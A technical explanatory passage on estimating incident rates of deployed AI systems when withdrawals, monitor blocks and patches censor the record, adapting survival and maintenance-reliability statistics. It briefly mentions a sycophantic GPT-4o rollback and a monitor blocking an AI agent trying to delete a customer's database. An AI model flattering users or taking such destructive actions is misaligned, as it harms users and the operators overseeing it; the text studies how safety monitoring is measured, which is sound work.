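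Cook and colleagues also applied the weights to their breast cancer trial. In the placebo group, the rate of leaving the study rose with each skeletal complication. Without weights, the drug pamidronate appeared to reduce the complication rate to 0.540 times the placebo rate (95% interval 0.45 to 0.65). With weights, the ratio was 0.558 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.80).

The estimated effect hardly changed, but the standard error on the log scale nearly doubled, from 0.095 to 0.182. Discarding almost three-quarters of the patients would have lost roughly as much precision. Cook and colleagues conclude from their simulations that weighting loses little precision, but the loss can be much larger in real data, as it was in this trial. They also had to restrict this analysis to the first 18 months, because some estimates of $G$ were close to zero after that.

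### When no comparable deployment remains

IPCW relies on the positivity assumption, so it fails if deployments with a particular record are certain to be withdrawn. Suppose the operator of the 40-deployment fleet had withdrawn all 20 deployments that had an incident in month 1. Only the 20 without an incident would remain, each with a weight of 1, and the estimate for month 2 would be 0.10 instead of 0.25.

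These weights look normal individually because the calculation leaves out the deployments that had no chance of remaining in service. The problem shows in their sum, which is 20 when it should be roughly 40, the number of deployments that started.

For the same reason, weighting can't correct the estimate for the two-class fleet in the previous section. All the deployments in service at any given time had the same incident-free record, so they would get equal weights and the estimate would not change.

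Fleet-wide suspensions such as Cruise's also violate positivity. *Nonparametric efficient causal estimation of the intervention-specific expected number of recurrent events* notes that positivity may limit the time horizon for which an estimate is possible. For Cruise, weighting could at best correct for cars that left service before the suspension.

If only some operators withdraw a system after a first incident, the systems that remain in service may be used to estimate how often the withdrawn ones would have had later incidents. If one in five deployments across all operators stays in service after a first incident, each of these would get a weight of 5. This assumes that the remaining systems have the same later incident rate as the withdrawn ones would have had. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, the operators that kept their systems also had better-trained staff.

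An operator could also create the comparison deliberately. After minor incidents, such as a robot brushing against a shelf, it could randomly choose one in four of the affected deployments to keep in service. The probability of remaining would then be known exactly, and each remaining deployment would get a weight of 4. No responsible operator would do this after a serious injury, so this design can't be used to estimate incident rates for systems withdrawn for the most serious reasons.

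### Very large weights

A small chance of remaining in service is less of a problem than no chance, but it can still make the estimate unusable. Suppose the operator of the 40 deployments keeps only one of the 20 that had an incident, so that deployment gets a weight of 20. If the other 20 deployments have two incidents in month 2, the weighted rate is 22/40, or 0.55, if the retained deployment has an incident and 2/40, or 0.05, if it doesn't. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the estimates average to the correct 0.25, but neither estimate is close to it.

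Analysts often cap such weights, a practice called truncation. With a cap of 5, the two possible estimates are 7/25, or 0.28, and 2/25, or 0.08. They are closer together than the uncapped estimates, but their average is only 0.16. The cap reduces the typical error from 0.24 to 0.13, so it is worthwhile in a fleet this small. In a very large fleet with the same withdrawal policy, the uncapped estimate would be almost exactly right, while the capped one would stay near 0.16.

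*A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* describes the same trade-off for treatment weights: truncation reduces variance but introduces a bias that larger samples don't remove. A common rule replaces the smallest and largest 1% of weights with the values at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and stricter rules use the 5th and 95th. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated patients in poor health who rarely went untreated. Even minor violations of this kind could substantially destabilize the estimates, and aggressive truncation worsened the problem. These weights were also for treatments, but censoring weights have the same form, so it seems wise to report a fleet's incident rate under several truncation limits.

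The way the weights enter the formula also affects stability. *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several estimators of the probability of surviving without an event. All of them used the exact censoring probabilities, so the differences in their results came only from how each estimator was built. The table gives the typical error for 100 subjects, 27% of whom had an observed event, at a time when the true probability was 0.317.

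| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Weighted events divided by the total weight of subjects still at risk | 0.12 |
| No weights (Kaplan-Meier) | 0.16 |
| Weighted number of survivors divided by the original sample size | 0.24 |
| Each event weighted once, by the chance of observing it | 0.39 |

Two of the weighted estimators did worse than using no weights. With 5,000 subjects, the error of the last one fell to 0.04, while the unweighted error stayed above 0.13. So in small samples, applying correct weights poorly can cause more error than the censoring itself.

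The weighted Nelson-Aalen formula resembles the most stable of these estimators because it divides by the total weight of the deployments in service. In the 40-deployment example, suppose that by chance 12 of the 20 deployments with an incident stayed in service instead of 10, and the analyst still gave each a weight of 2. Those 12 and the other 20 deployments would have a total weight of 44 and 11.6 weighted incidents. Dividing by 44 gives 0.26, which is closer to the correct 0.25 than the 0.29 from dividing by 40, the original number of deployments.

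Chen and colleagues also warn against formulas that use only observed events to estimate how many subjects survive. When they ended every follow-up at time 6, two such formulas settled near 0.09 and 0.12 at time 5, although the true value was 0.317. Neither formula could count subjects whose events would have come after the study closed. This matters for AI fleets because any study of them has a closing date, and many deployments will have no incident before it.

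### Adding a model of the incidents

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with predictions of each deployment's incidents, and is correct in large samples if either part is correct. One simple version for the rate in a given month is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\hat r_i + \frac{Y_i}{\hat G_i}(n_i - \hat r_i)\right],$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the number of incidents predicted from deployment $i$'s record and $n_i$ is the number it had. The formula starts with a prediction for every deployment, including the withdrawn ones, and then uses the weighted errors of the remaining ones to correct it.

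In month 2 of the original example, an analyst might predict 0.3 incidents for deployments with an earlier incident when the true figure is 0.4. The predictions alone give $(20 \times 0.3 + 20 \times 0.1)/40 = 0.20$. The ten surviving deployments with an earlier incident had 0.1 more incidents than predicted on average, so with weights of 2 they add $10 \times 2 \times 0.1/40 = 0.05$, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.25. If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is still 0.25.

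Estimators of this kind are harder to construct when incidents recur and another event can end the process. Baer and colleagues propose one for medical studies and show that an earlier proposal described as doubly robust was not. *Nonparametric efficient causal estimation of the intervention-specific expected number of recurrent events* criticizes their approach for leaving out the history of recurrent events. Its own estimator uses a flexible algorithm to learn how past events affect both new events and censoring. This estimator would suit AI systems better wherever incidents prompt withdrawals.

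Positivity is still necessary with a second model. If no deployment stays in service after an incident, the analyst can predict what the withdrawn ones would have done, but has no observed errors with which to correct those predictions, so the result depends entirely on them.

### The records an operator would need

The accuracy of the weights depends on how completely the operator recorded what influenced withdrawals. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that calculating them requires information about censored subjects, which is often unavailable. An AI operator would therefore have to keep the records of withdrawn systems, including everything it knew just before deciding to withdraw each one.

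The records for each deployment and period should include the number, dates and severity of incidents, as well as near misses. They should list alerts from automated monitors along with the threshold in force, because a lower threshold produces more alerts from the same behavior. They should also include press coverage, because an incident reported in a newspaper may lead to a withdrawal when an identical but unreported one does not. When that happens, the analyst can compare the withdrawn system with a similar one that stayed in service.

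The model can omit causes of withdrawal that don't predict incidents. For example, if contracts expire on dates unrelated to safety, the expiry date predicts withdrawals but not incidents. Including it would make the weights more variable without reducing bias.

The timing of the records matters as much as their content. Xuan and colleagues list infrequent measurement as one source of bias that can remain after weighting. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of its release, so a monthly table would have no row between the first warnings and the rollback. For chatbots, the analyst might need daily or even hourly records.

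The version number shows which deployments the operator might withdraw together. Suppose 3,000 customers use ten versions of a system and the operator withdraws three versions completely. The log would contain hundreds of ended deployments but only three withdrawal decisions, too few for a regression with several predictors. No deployments of the withdrawn versions would remain, so they could be represented only by other versions, which might have different faults.

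The record should also show what happened to the systems that stayed in service. Wen and colleagues argue that an analyst who asks what would have happened without certain censoring events should specify how those events would have been prevented. If an operator keeps a robot in service after a collision but adds a human supervisor, the robot's later record shows how a withdrawn robot might have performed with a supervisor. Giving that record more weight doesn't reveal the incident rate without supervision.

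### Censoring weights in tests of language models

Some published studies apply censoring weights to AI systems in laboratory tests in which the analyst controls when observation ends. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied how many responses a language model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. They wanted a lower bound for each prompt such that, for 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response would come no earlier than the bound.

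Unsafe responses can be so rare that generating enough to see one for every prompt would take too much computation. Davidov and colleagues therefore start from a model's rough prediction for each prompt and calibrate it on a separate set of prompts. They randomly select some of these prompts and generate responses only for those, up to a limit based on each prompt's prediction. A prompt with a one-in-five chance of selection gets a weight of 5 if selected.

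The analyst sets these probabilities, so the method does not need a model of withdrawal, which could be wrong. The analyst can also limit the weights in advance. The largest possible weight is the maximum number of responses per prompt divided by the average budget per prompt, or 1 if that is greater. With a maximum of 200 responses and an average budget of 50, no weight can exceed 4. Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities that make the average weight as small as the budget allows.

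The experiment tested the method on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with a dataset of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxicity. It took about 30 million responses, which an automatic classifier labeled as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. A simpler method that set the limits without regard to the prompt gave invalid and highly variable bounds when the budget was small.

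The guarantee depends on fixing the limit before seeing any responses. An analyst who stopped early on prompts with worrying responses would make the censoring informative. Operators face this problem with deployed systems because they withdraw systems in response to what those systems do. They could still use the same design for audits by randomly choosing in advance how many sessions to review at each site. This would give known weights to account for the unreviewed sessions, but not for the months lost to withdrawal.

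*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The paper evaluates agents' forecasts of whether they will succeed, including in runs that end before the outcome is known. Its assumption of non-informative censoring holds if every run is stopped at a fixed number of steps, but not if a monitor stops runs because they seem likely to fail.

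Raghu and colleagues score each forecast for an unfinished run according to the probability that the run would have succeeded, rather than using IPCW. They assume failure when they have no estimate of that probability. In one check, they estimated the probability by continuing runs many times from where they had stopped. This method could in principle show what would have happened if a monitor had not stopped an agent in a test environment, though it is impossible with patients. It is much harder with a system withdrawn from public use, since the analyst would also have to recreate its users and their reactions.

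## Withdrawal on a warning: methods from maintenance records

Reweighting needs a record of each warning and some deployments that stayed in service despite it. Maintenance engineers often have neither. A mechanic who hears a bearing grind replaces it, so nobody learns when it would have failed. Engineers have therefore developed methods that need only when each part left service, whether it had failed, and an assumption about how reliably the crew notices trouble.

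Let $X$ be the time when a part would fail if nobody intervened, and let $Z$ be the time when the crew would remove it. Only the earlier event happens, so the log contains $\min(X,Z)$ and which event occurred. Engineers call $X$ the latent failure time because it is unobserved if the crew removes the part first.

The usual estimates treat $X$ and $Z$ as independent, as if the crew ignored the part's condition. *Assessing the impact of preventive maintenance based on censored data* (2004) calls this assumption most unlikely to be valid for preventive maintenance. In *Mathematical Models for Reliability Data*, Bunea (2003) uses the term "naked" rate for the failure rate parts would have without maintenance. The equivalent for an AI system is the incident rate it would have if it were kept running.

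### Random signs censoring

Cooke (1996), in *The Design of Reliability Data-Bases .2. Competing Risk and Data-Compression*, presented models in which maintenance intercepts developing faults. The simplest, random signs censoring, assumes that whether the crew prevents a failure is independent of the time $X$ at which the part would have failed. A part gives some signal before it fails, and the crew notices it with the same probability $q$ whether the part would have lasted a month or ten years. The time of removal, $Z$, can still depend heavily on $X$. The name refers to the sign of $Z - X$, which is negative if maintenance comes first.

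The assumption has a consequence that takes one line to derive. Among parts that fail in service,

$$P(X \le t \mid X < Z) = \frac{P(X \le t)\,P(X < Z)}{P(X < Z)} = P(X \le t).$$

The failures that the crew misses are a random sample of all the failures that would have occurred without maintenance, so the observed failure times have the same distribution as the full set would have had. Lindqvist and Skogsrud (2006) call this result "somewhat surprising" in *Modelling of Dependent Competing Risks by First Passage Times of Wiener Processes*.

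Suppose 1,000 parts have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per month, and the crew removes 80% of them just before they would fail. Each part runs for about ten months on average, which gives 10,000 months of operation and 200 failures. Dividing failures by total operating time gives 0.02 per month, a fifth of the true rate. The 200 parts that failed ran for a total of 2,000 months, and dividing 200 by 2,000 gives the correct rate of 0.1 per month.

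Leaving out the exposure of parts that never failed would normally exaggerate the rate. Leaving it out works here because every part ended in a failure or a removal, and the removed parts would have failed at the same ages as the others. If some parts are still running when the study closes, the analyst has to include them, because otherwise the longest lives would be missing.

### Checking the order of removals and failures

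Random signs censoring has one testable implication. The forestalled failures would have come at the same ages as the observed ones, and each removal came before the failure it prevented. Removals must therefore run earlier than observed failures:

$$P(Z \le t \mid Z < X) > P(X \le t \mid X < Z) \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

An analyst can test the random signs assumption by plotting the two curves. If they cross by more than chance would explain, the assumption is wrong. Cooke proved that when the curves don't cross, some random signs model could have produced the data, though this doesn't show that one did.

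Other models might also have produced these records. In the example, removals come slightly earlier than failures. Suppose that in a second fleet, parts fail at a true rate of 0.02 per month and the crew removes them at random at a rate of 0.08, regardless of their condition. This fleet would also have about 200 failures and 800 removals in 10,000 months, at practically the same ages. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, reports a proof by Bedford and Meilijson that, for constant rates of failure and removal, such data are compatible with any constant underlying failure rate from 0.02 up to just under 0.1. Assuming that removals are independent of failures gives 0.02, the most optimistic value. Choosing between 0.02 and 0.1 requires knowing why the crew removes parts, because the records alone can't determine the rate. This is a general problem with censored data.

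The check is more useful when warnings come well before failures. Dauxois, Jomhoori and Yousefzadeh (2014), in *Testing an “Exponential Delay Time model” against a “Random Sign Censoring model”*, simulated removals spread evenly over the time before each failure. With 200 complete records, their test detected the earlier removals in 99% of simulations. With 50 records, half of them censored for other reasons, it detected them in only 29%.

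Results from real machines are mixed. Bunea analyzed 22 events in offshore gas turbines, 8 critical failures and 14 lesser ones that crews repaired, and could reject equal timing at the 2.8% level. Dauxois and colleagues found no significant difference in timing in 338 events from two compressors at a Norsk Hydro ammonia plant (p = 0.37). They preferred a delay-time model for these compressors, in which a fault develops first and is then followed by either failure or maintenance, whichever comes first, with the two times independent of each other.

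Mixing different kinds of parts can even reverse the order. When Bunea treated the compressors' electrical failures as the failures of interest and the mechanical ones as censoring, the electrical failures tended to occur earlier than the mechanical ones. Bunea attributed this to the variety of components, including pumps, valves and motors, some of which fail much sooner than others. A fleet of AI systems could be just as varied, so an analyst should compare removals and incidents within groups of similar deployments.

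### When the crew acts

Random signs censoring leaves open how long before a failure the crew acts. The repair alert model, which Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance*, extended to records with other kinds of censoring, adds this. For a part that would have failed at age $x$ and that the crew removes in time, the probability of removal by age $z$ is

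$$P(Z \le z \mid Z < X,\ X = x) = \frac{A(z)}{A(x)}, \qquad 0 < z \le x.$$

The slope of $A$ describes how alert the crew is at each age. A convenient choice is $A(t) = t^\beta$, for which removal comes on average at a fraction $\beta/(\beta+1)$ of the part's potential life. If $\beta$ is 1, removal is equally likely at any moment before the failure. If $\beta$ is very large, the crew removes the part shortly before it would fail and wastes little useful life.

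This version gives the size of the error in general. Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve (2003), in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance*, derive the average time until a part fails or the crew removes it:

$$E[\min(X,Z)] = E[X]\left(1 - \frac{q}{\beta+1}\right).$$

Only a fraction $1-q$ of these records end in failure. For a constant failure rate, it follows that

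$$\frac{\text{failures divided by operating time}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{1-q}{1-q/(\beta+1)}.$$

The table gives this ratio for different crews.

| Failures forestalled | Removal just before failure | Removal at 80% of potential life ($\beta=4$) | Removal halfway ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The more often maintenance removes parts before they fail, the more the failure count overstates the parts' reliability. Early removal also cuts the operating time in the denominator of the failure rate, which reduces the error somewhat.

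The analyst estimates the model by finding the values of the failure rate $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $q$ that make the whole record most probable. A failure at age $x$ contributes $(1-q)\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$, a removal contributes the probability density of a removal at that age, and a record that ended for an unrelated reason contributes the probability that neither event had yet happened. A good fit is weak evidence for the general model because, by a theorem in Lindqvist and Langseth, any pair of curves in the right order has essentially one repair alert model that reproduces it exactly.

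#### A signal on the way to failure

Lindqvist and Skogsrud describe a physical process that would produce random signs censoring. The wear of a part follows a Wiener process, a random path that drifts upward at an average speed $\nu$. When wear first reaches a level $s$, the part gives a signal. With probability $q$ the crew notices and removes it at that moment. Otherwise wear continues to a higher level $c$, where the part fails. With the random variation scaled to 1, the failure time has the density

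$$f(t) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,t^{-3/2}\exp\left\{-\frac{(c-\nu t)^2}{2t}\right\},$$

and its average is $c/\nu$.

A part that wears quickly reaches both the signal level and the failure level early, so the signal and failure times are closely related. But the chance of noticing the signal is the same for fast and slow wear, which is all that random signs censoring requires. This still holds if the signal level varies from part to part, as long as the level is unrelated to the path of wear.

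### Aircraft radios and an offshore compressor

The two models share a test case from the 1950s. An airline removed radio transmitter-receivers from its aircraft when the units seemed to have failed. The maintenance center confirmed 218 failures, but another 107 units worked normally on arrival. The airline also removed every unit that reached 630 hours, which censored 44 records. Researchers treat the confirmed failures as $X$ and the unconfirmed ones as $Z$.

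The second data set comes from OREDA, a database of equipment on offshore oil and gas installations, and covers one compressor. The compressor had 12 critical failures, which immediately stopped its output, and 29 lesser faults that the crew repaired before they became critical. Another 37 records ended for other reasons, mostly different types of failure. Lindqvist and Langseth fitted the repair alert model with a constant failure rate to both data sets. The table gives their estimates with 95% intervals.

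| | Aircraft radios | OREDA compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 218 | 12 |
| Removals or maintenance | 107 | 29 |
| Censored for other reasons | 44 | 37 |
| Failure rate $\lambda$ | 0.0031 per hour (0.0027 to 0.0035) | 0.018 per time unit (0.010 to 0.029) |
| Timing of removal $\beta$ | 4.44 (2.08 to infinity) | 1.00 (0.55 to 2.74) |
| Share forestalled $q$ | 0.32 (0.27 to 0.37) | 0.62 (0.46 to 0.77) |

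The OREDA records total 1,380 time units, whose true length is confidential. Dividing the 12 critical failures by this total gives a rate of 0.0087, less than half the fitted rate of 0.018 and below its 95% interval. Using only the records that ended in critical failure would give 12/367, or 0.033. This is too high because other types of failure ended many records early, so long lives had less chance of ending in an observed critical failure. The fitted model allows for both kinds of censoring.

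The 0.018 estimate still depends on the model's assumptions. Langseth and Lindqvist (2004), in *Competing risks for repairable systems*, chose random signs censoring for this compressor because a lesser fault was by definition one that could develop into a critical one. They stress that the data can't prove the model correct and recommend discussing its assumptions with people who know the equipment. The fit in the table also assumes that every repair made the compressor as good as new, which they rejected.

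The estimated failure rate for the radios depends most on how the unconfirmed failures are interpreted. The fitted $\beta$ of 4.44 implies that the airline removed these units after about 82% of their potential life, which would mean the crew caught real faults shortly before they became permanent. But the removals might have been false alarms unrelated to any coming failure. Lindqvist and colleagues tested a model with independent constant rates and could not reject it (p ≈ 0.15). Under independence, the formula above gives a failure rate of roughly 0.0022 per hour instead of 0.0031.

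In an earlier fit by Lindqvist and colleagues, leaving out the 44 radios still working at 630 hours raised the estimated failure rate by 44%, to 0.0045, which is why such units belong in the analysis. The Wiener-process model gave an average life of about 370 hours, compared with 323 hours for the repair alert model, and put the signal about 59 hours before failure. Lindqvist and Skogsrud considered the Wiener model's fit unsatisfactory below 400 hours and found that the repair alert model fitted much better. They also noted that removals did not clearly happen earlier than failures in the first 100 hours.

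### A delay between the alert and the removal

In *The alert-delay competing risks model for maintenance analysis*, Dijoux and Gaudoin (2009) proposed a model that fits some data sets the repair alert model cannot. The model's delay can violate the assumption of random signs censoring.

Suppose that parts fail at a constant rate of 0.1 per month and that each gives an alert after 80% of its life. The crew takes one month on average to remove a part after an alert, with a constant chance of acting at each moment. If a part would fail after two months, the crew has 12 days to act and prevents 33% of such failures. If it would last 20 months, the crew has four months and prevents 98%. The failures that still happen therefore tend to be early, at 3.3 months on average, while removals happen at 11.3 months on average. Assuming random signs censoring would give an estimated failure rate of 0.3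 per month, three times the true rate. Dividing failures by total operating time would give 0.038.

The order check would reveal the problem, since removals tend to come later than failures. The delay does no harm if the alert always comes a fixed time before failure. If that time were two weeks, for example, the crew would be equally likely to act in time whatever the part's age, except for parts that fail within their first two weeks.

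### Extending the models to AI monitors and near misses

Engineers developed these models for machines. When they are extended to AI systems, $X$ becomes the time when a deployment would have had its first incident, and $Z$ becomes the time when the operator withdraws it because of a near miss or a monitor alert. Warehouse E, where staff expected an accident and had the robots withdrawn, would be a case in which $Z$ came first.

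Suppose an operator follows 60 robot sites until each has a collision or is withdrawn. Fifteen have a collision, after 8 months on average, and the operator withdraws the other 45 on a warning, after 6 months on average. Dividing collisions by total exposure gives 15/390, or 0.038 per month. Under random signs censoring with a constant rate, the estimate uses only the exposure at the 15 sites that had collisions, which gives 15/120, or 0.125 per month, with a 95% interval of 0.070 to 0.196. The operator must have recorded that a warning ended each withdrawn deployment, but not what the warning was.

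#### Whether a warning precedes a particular incident

The estimate of 0.125 makes sense only if each warning was a stage on the way to a collision. Unlike mechanical parts, a fixed version of software doesn't wear out, although its users, data and surroundings may change. A near miss could be another chance event at the same site. If a site has 0.4 near misses and 0.1 collisions a month, all independent, and the operator withdraws it at the first near miss, incidents divided by exposure correctly gives 0.1, while assuming random signs censoring would give 0.5.

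The link is clearest when a monitor blocks individual actions, such as an AI agent's attempt to delete a customer's database. The analyst then knows almost exactly when the incident would have happened, and can count each justified block as an incident. With 200 incidents and 800 blocks, all justified, in 10,000 hours of use, the rate without the monitor would be 0.1 incidents per hour. If half the blocks were false alarms, it would be 0.06. Reviewers can estimate the share of false alarms by examining a sample of blocked actions, and the calculation doesn't need the random signs assumption.

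#### Whether detection depends on timing

For warnings that come well before an incident, random signs censoring requires that the chance of acting on them be unrelated to when the incident would have come. Operators may violate this assumption by improving their monitors during a deployment. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 incidents per month, and the operator withdraws systems just before 50% of the incidents due in the first ten months and 90% of those due later. The remaining incidents are disproportionately early, so an estimate that assumes random signs censoring would be 0.17 per month.

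If staff instead grow complacent and the two percentages are swapped, the estimate is 0.063. The order check detects only the error from the improving monitor, where withdrawals tend to come later than incidents. When staff grow complacent, withdrawals tend to come earlier, as random signs censoring predicts, so the analyst would have no hint that the estimate is too low.

A monitor may also miss the most serious faults. Suppose that, without a monitor, 900 of 1,000 deployments would have a minor incident after 5 months on average, and the other 100 would have a serious one after 20 months. If the monitor prevents 90% of the minor incidents and 50% of the serious ones, 90 minor and 50 serious incidents remain. The share of serious incidents then appears to be 36% instead of 10%, and the average time to an incident appears to be 10.4 months instead of 6.5. If the two kinds arise independently,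 the analyst could estimate each separately and treat the other as censoring, as in the OREDA analysis.

An operator could test the assumption by running its current monitor over logs of incidents that predate the monitor, to see whether the share it detects changes with the age of the deployment or the severity of the fault. This test shows only whether the monitor would have raised an alert, so the operator would also need to know how often and how quickly its staff act on alerts. Dated records of every warning would also help. *The signal model* (Bedford, Dewan and colleagues, 2011) estimates a system's lifetime from censored data by modelling the signals the system gives off as it degrades.

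#### A monitor that misses nothing

If the operator forestalls every incident, there are no observed failures for random signs censoring to use. Bunea describes a model of Cooke's for this case, called random clipping, which requires a constant incident rate $\lambda$ and a warning time $W$ that is independent of $X$. The operator withdraws each system at $X - W$. Among systems that give no warning at launch,

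$$P(X - W > t \mid X > W) = \frac{E[e^{-\lambda(W+t)}]}{E[e^{-\lambda W}]} = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The withdrawal times then have the same distribution as the times of the incidents they prevented, however long the warning. If an operator withdraws 50 systems after an average of ten months, the incident rate without withdrawals would be about 0.1 per system per month. The log would contain no incidents in 500 system-months, and the usual formula would give a 95% upper limit of 0.006. The estimate of 0.1 is right only if every warning was genuine, because it counts each false alarm as a prevented incident.

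## Patches and the appearance of improvement

An operator that patches a system instead of withdrawing it keeps receiving incident reports, but they are now about a changed system. The patch ends the old version's record and starts the new version's, usually in the same deployment and with the same users. If incidents prompted the patch, they also determined the timing of that split, which makes the two records hard to compare.

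### Three ways to treat a patch

An analyst can ignore the patch, censor the old version's record at the patch, or model the rate as changing with each repair. To compare these treatments, take the earlier fleet in which 500 deployments average 0.1 incidents a month and another 500 average 1.0. Suppose the operator patches each deployment at its first incident, and the patch halves the rate wherever it goes. Over 12 months the expected record would be:

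| Deployments | Months before the patch | Incidents before | Months after the patch | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rate | 3,494 | 349 | 2,506 | 125 |
| High-rate | 500 | 500 | 5,500 | 2,750 |

The true averages are 0.55 incidents per deployment per month for the old version and 0.275 for the patched one.

Ignoring the patch gives 3,724 incidents in 12,000 months, or 0.31 per month. Customers experienced this rate under the patching policy. An operator could use it to plan support staffing, but it is not the incident rate of either version unless the patch changed nothing.

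If the old version's record is censored at the patch, its estimated rate is 0.213, the same as under withdrawal at the first incident, and the new version's is 2,875/8,006, or 0.359. The patch halved the rate at every site but appears to have raised it by 69%, because high-rate deployments supply only an eighth of the months before the patch and more than two-thirds of the months after it. The censoring is informative because an incident triggers the patch that ends the old version's record. Reweighting can't correct this here, since no deployment stays unpatched after an incident.

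The third treatment follows each deployment through its patches. If $K_i(t)$ is the number of patches that deployment $i$ has received by time $t$, a simple model is

$$\lambda_i(t) = Z_i\,\lambda_0\,\rho^{K_i(t)},$$

where $Z_i$ is the deployment's frailty and each patch multiplies the rate by $\rho$. The patch doesn't censor anything in this model, because the deployment remains under observation. An analyst who knows which half each deployment belongs to will find that $\rho$ is 0.5 in both. One who doesn't can learn it from later incidents, because the high-rate deployments average 5.5 more after the patch and the patched low-rate ones only 0.36. Withdrawal at the first incident would have destroyed that information.

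This model assumes that the patch has the same proportional effect everywhere and, as with withdrawals, that the log contains whatever prompted it.

An operator that patches every deployment on the same day avoids the sorting, because the months before and after the patch cover the same mix of sites. But the operator may have chosen that day because the previous month was bad.

### Regression to the mean

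Suppose a system has a constant rate of 2 incidents a month, and its developer patches it after any month with 4 or more. Under the Poisson model, about one month in seven is that bad. The average number of incidents in those months is

$$E[N \mid N \ge 4] = \frac{2\,P(N \ge 3)}{P(N \ge 4)} \approx 4.53.$$

The following month averages 2 incidents, as every month does, so a useless patch seems to cut incidents by 56%. In nine cases out of ten, the month after a useless patch will have fewer incidents than the month that prompted it, so a developer could release a long series of useless patches and nearly all of them would appear to work. A patch that really halved the rate would seem to cut it by 78%.

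If incident rates differ between deployments, a high count in one month partly reflects a high underlying rate at that site, so the expected count for the next month stays above the fleet average. With a fleet average of 2 incidents a month and a frailty variance of 0.5, the gamma model implies that a site with 4 incidents in its first month will have an expected count of 3 in its second, even without a patch. The analyst should therefore compare the count in the month after the patch with 3.

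#### Leaving out the bad month

The simplest remedy is to leave out the month that triggered the patch and use the month before it as the baseline. That month averages 2 incidents, provided the analyst uses it regardless of its incident count. Using only the quiet months since the last patch overcorrects. Those months average 1.58 incidents, because any month with 4 or more would have triggered its own patch. A patch with no effect would therefore seem to raise incidents by 27%.

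Alternatively, the analyst can keep every month from launch up to the patch, including the bad one. On average that means six quiet months and one bad month, which together give the correct rate of 2. This works only when all deployments in the fleet share one rate, because otherwise the sorting problem returns.

#### Comparing with unpatched deployments

Deployments that had an equally bad month but received no patch show how far the count would have fallen without one. If the unpatched deployments go from 4.5 incidents to 2 while the patched ones go from 4.5 to 1, the patch has halved the rate. Both groups need to have had a bad month, because unpatched deployments with fewer than 4 incidents would rise from 1.58 to 2 on average, and comparing against them would make a useless patch look even better.

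The operator should choose at random which deployments to patch first, because customers who postpone updates may also be careless in other ways. Suppose 100 deployments have unusually many incidents one month, and the operator patches a random 50 at once and the other 50 a month later. If the patch halves the rate, the two groups will have about 50 and 100 incidents during the month between. The estimated ratio would be 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.70. The delay would lead to about 50 extra incidents, so this design too is suitable only when the incidents are minor.

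An operator can also stagger the rollout by patching random groups of deployments in successive weeks. Comparing patched and unpatched deployments in the same week removes the effect of other changes, such as a busy holiday season. A rollback like that of GPT-4o adds another comparison, because the earlier version runs both before and after the withdrawn one.

### Reliability growth models

Developers usually patch a system many times, and there may be too few incidents to estimate the effect of each patch. Reliability growth models replace the separate patches with a smooth curve. Most treat incidents as a non-homogeneous Poisson process, which is a Poisson process whose rate changes over time. For test vehicles, Hong and colleagues write it as

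$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t),$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance vehicle $i$ drives on day $t$, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the incident rate per thousand miles on that day. A vehicle that drives twice as far has twice as many expected incidents, and one that stays in the garage contributes nothing.

The models differ in the shape of $\Lambda_0(t)$, the expected number of incidents by time $t$ at one unit of exposure per day or month. Hong and colleagues used the first three curves below. The power law is another common choice. The parameters $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ have different meanings in each row.

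| Model | Expected incidents $\Lambda_0(t)$ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | $\theta_1^{-1}\ln(1+\theta_1\theta_2 t)$ | The rate falls quickly at first, then slowly, and incidents never stop |
| Gompertz | $\theta_1(\theta_3^{\theta_2^t}-\theta_3)$ | The rate can rise before it falls, and the total levels off |
| Weibull | $\theta_1(1-e^{-\theta_2 t^{\theta_3}})$ | The total levels off at $\theta_1$ |
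| Power law | $a\,t^b$ | The rate falls if $b<1$ and rises if $b>1$, and incidents never stop |

The Musa-Okumoto rate can also be written as $\theta_2 e^{-\theta_1\Lambda_0(t)}$, so each expected incident lowers the rate by the same proportion, as if every incident led to a similarly effective fix. A system that starts at 10 incidents a month, with a reduction of about 5% per incident, would have 39 incidents in its first year and end the year at 1.4 a month.

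For the power law, suppose $a = 10$ and $b = 0.5$. The system has 10 incidents in its first month and 30 by the end of its ninth. Its average over the nine months is 3.3 a month, but its current rate is only 1.7, because the current rate is always $b$ times the average. Quoting the average would therefore hide half of the improvement. If $b$ were above 1, the rate would be rising and the average would understate it.

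#### What a repair does to the rate

In these models, improvement comes gradually, and an individual repair leaves the rate where it was just before the incident. Engineers call this minimal repair. A perfect repair makes the system as good as new, so the rate returns to its initial value. This lowers the rate for a machine that wears out, but raises it for software whose developers have been removing faults, because the software's rate was highest at the start.

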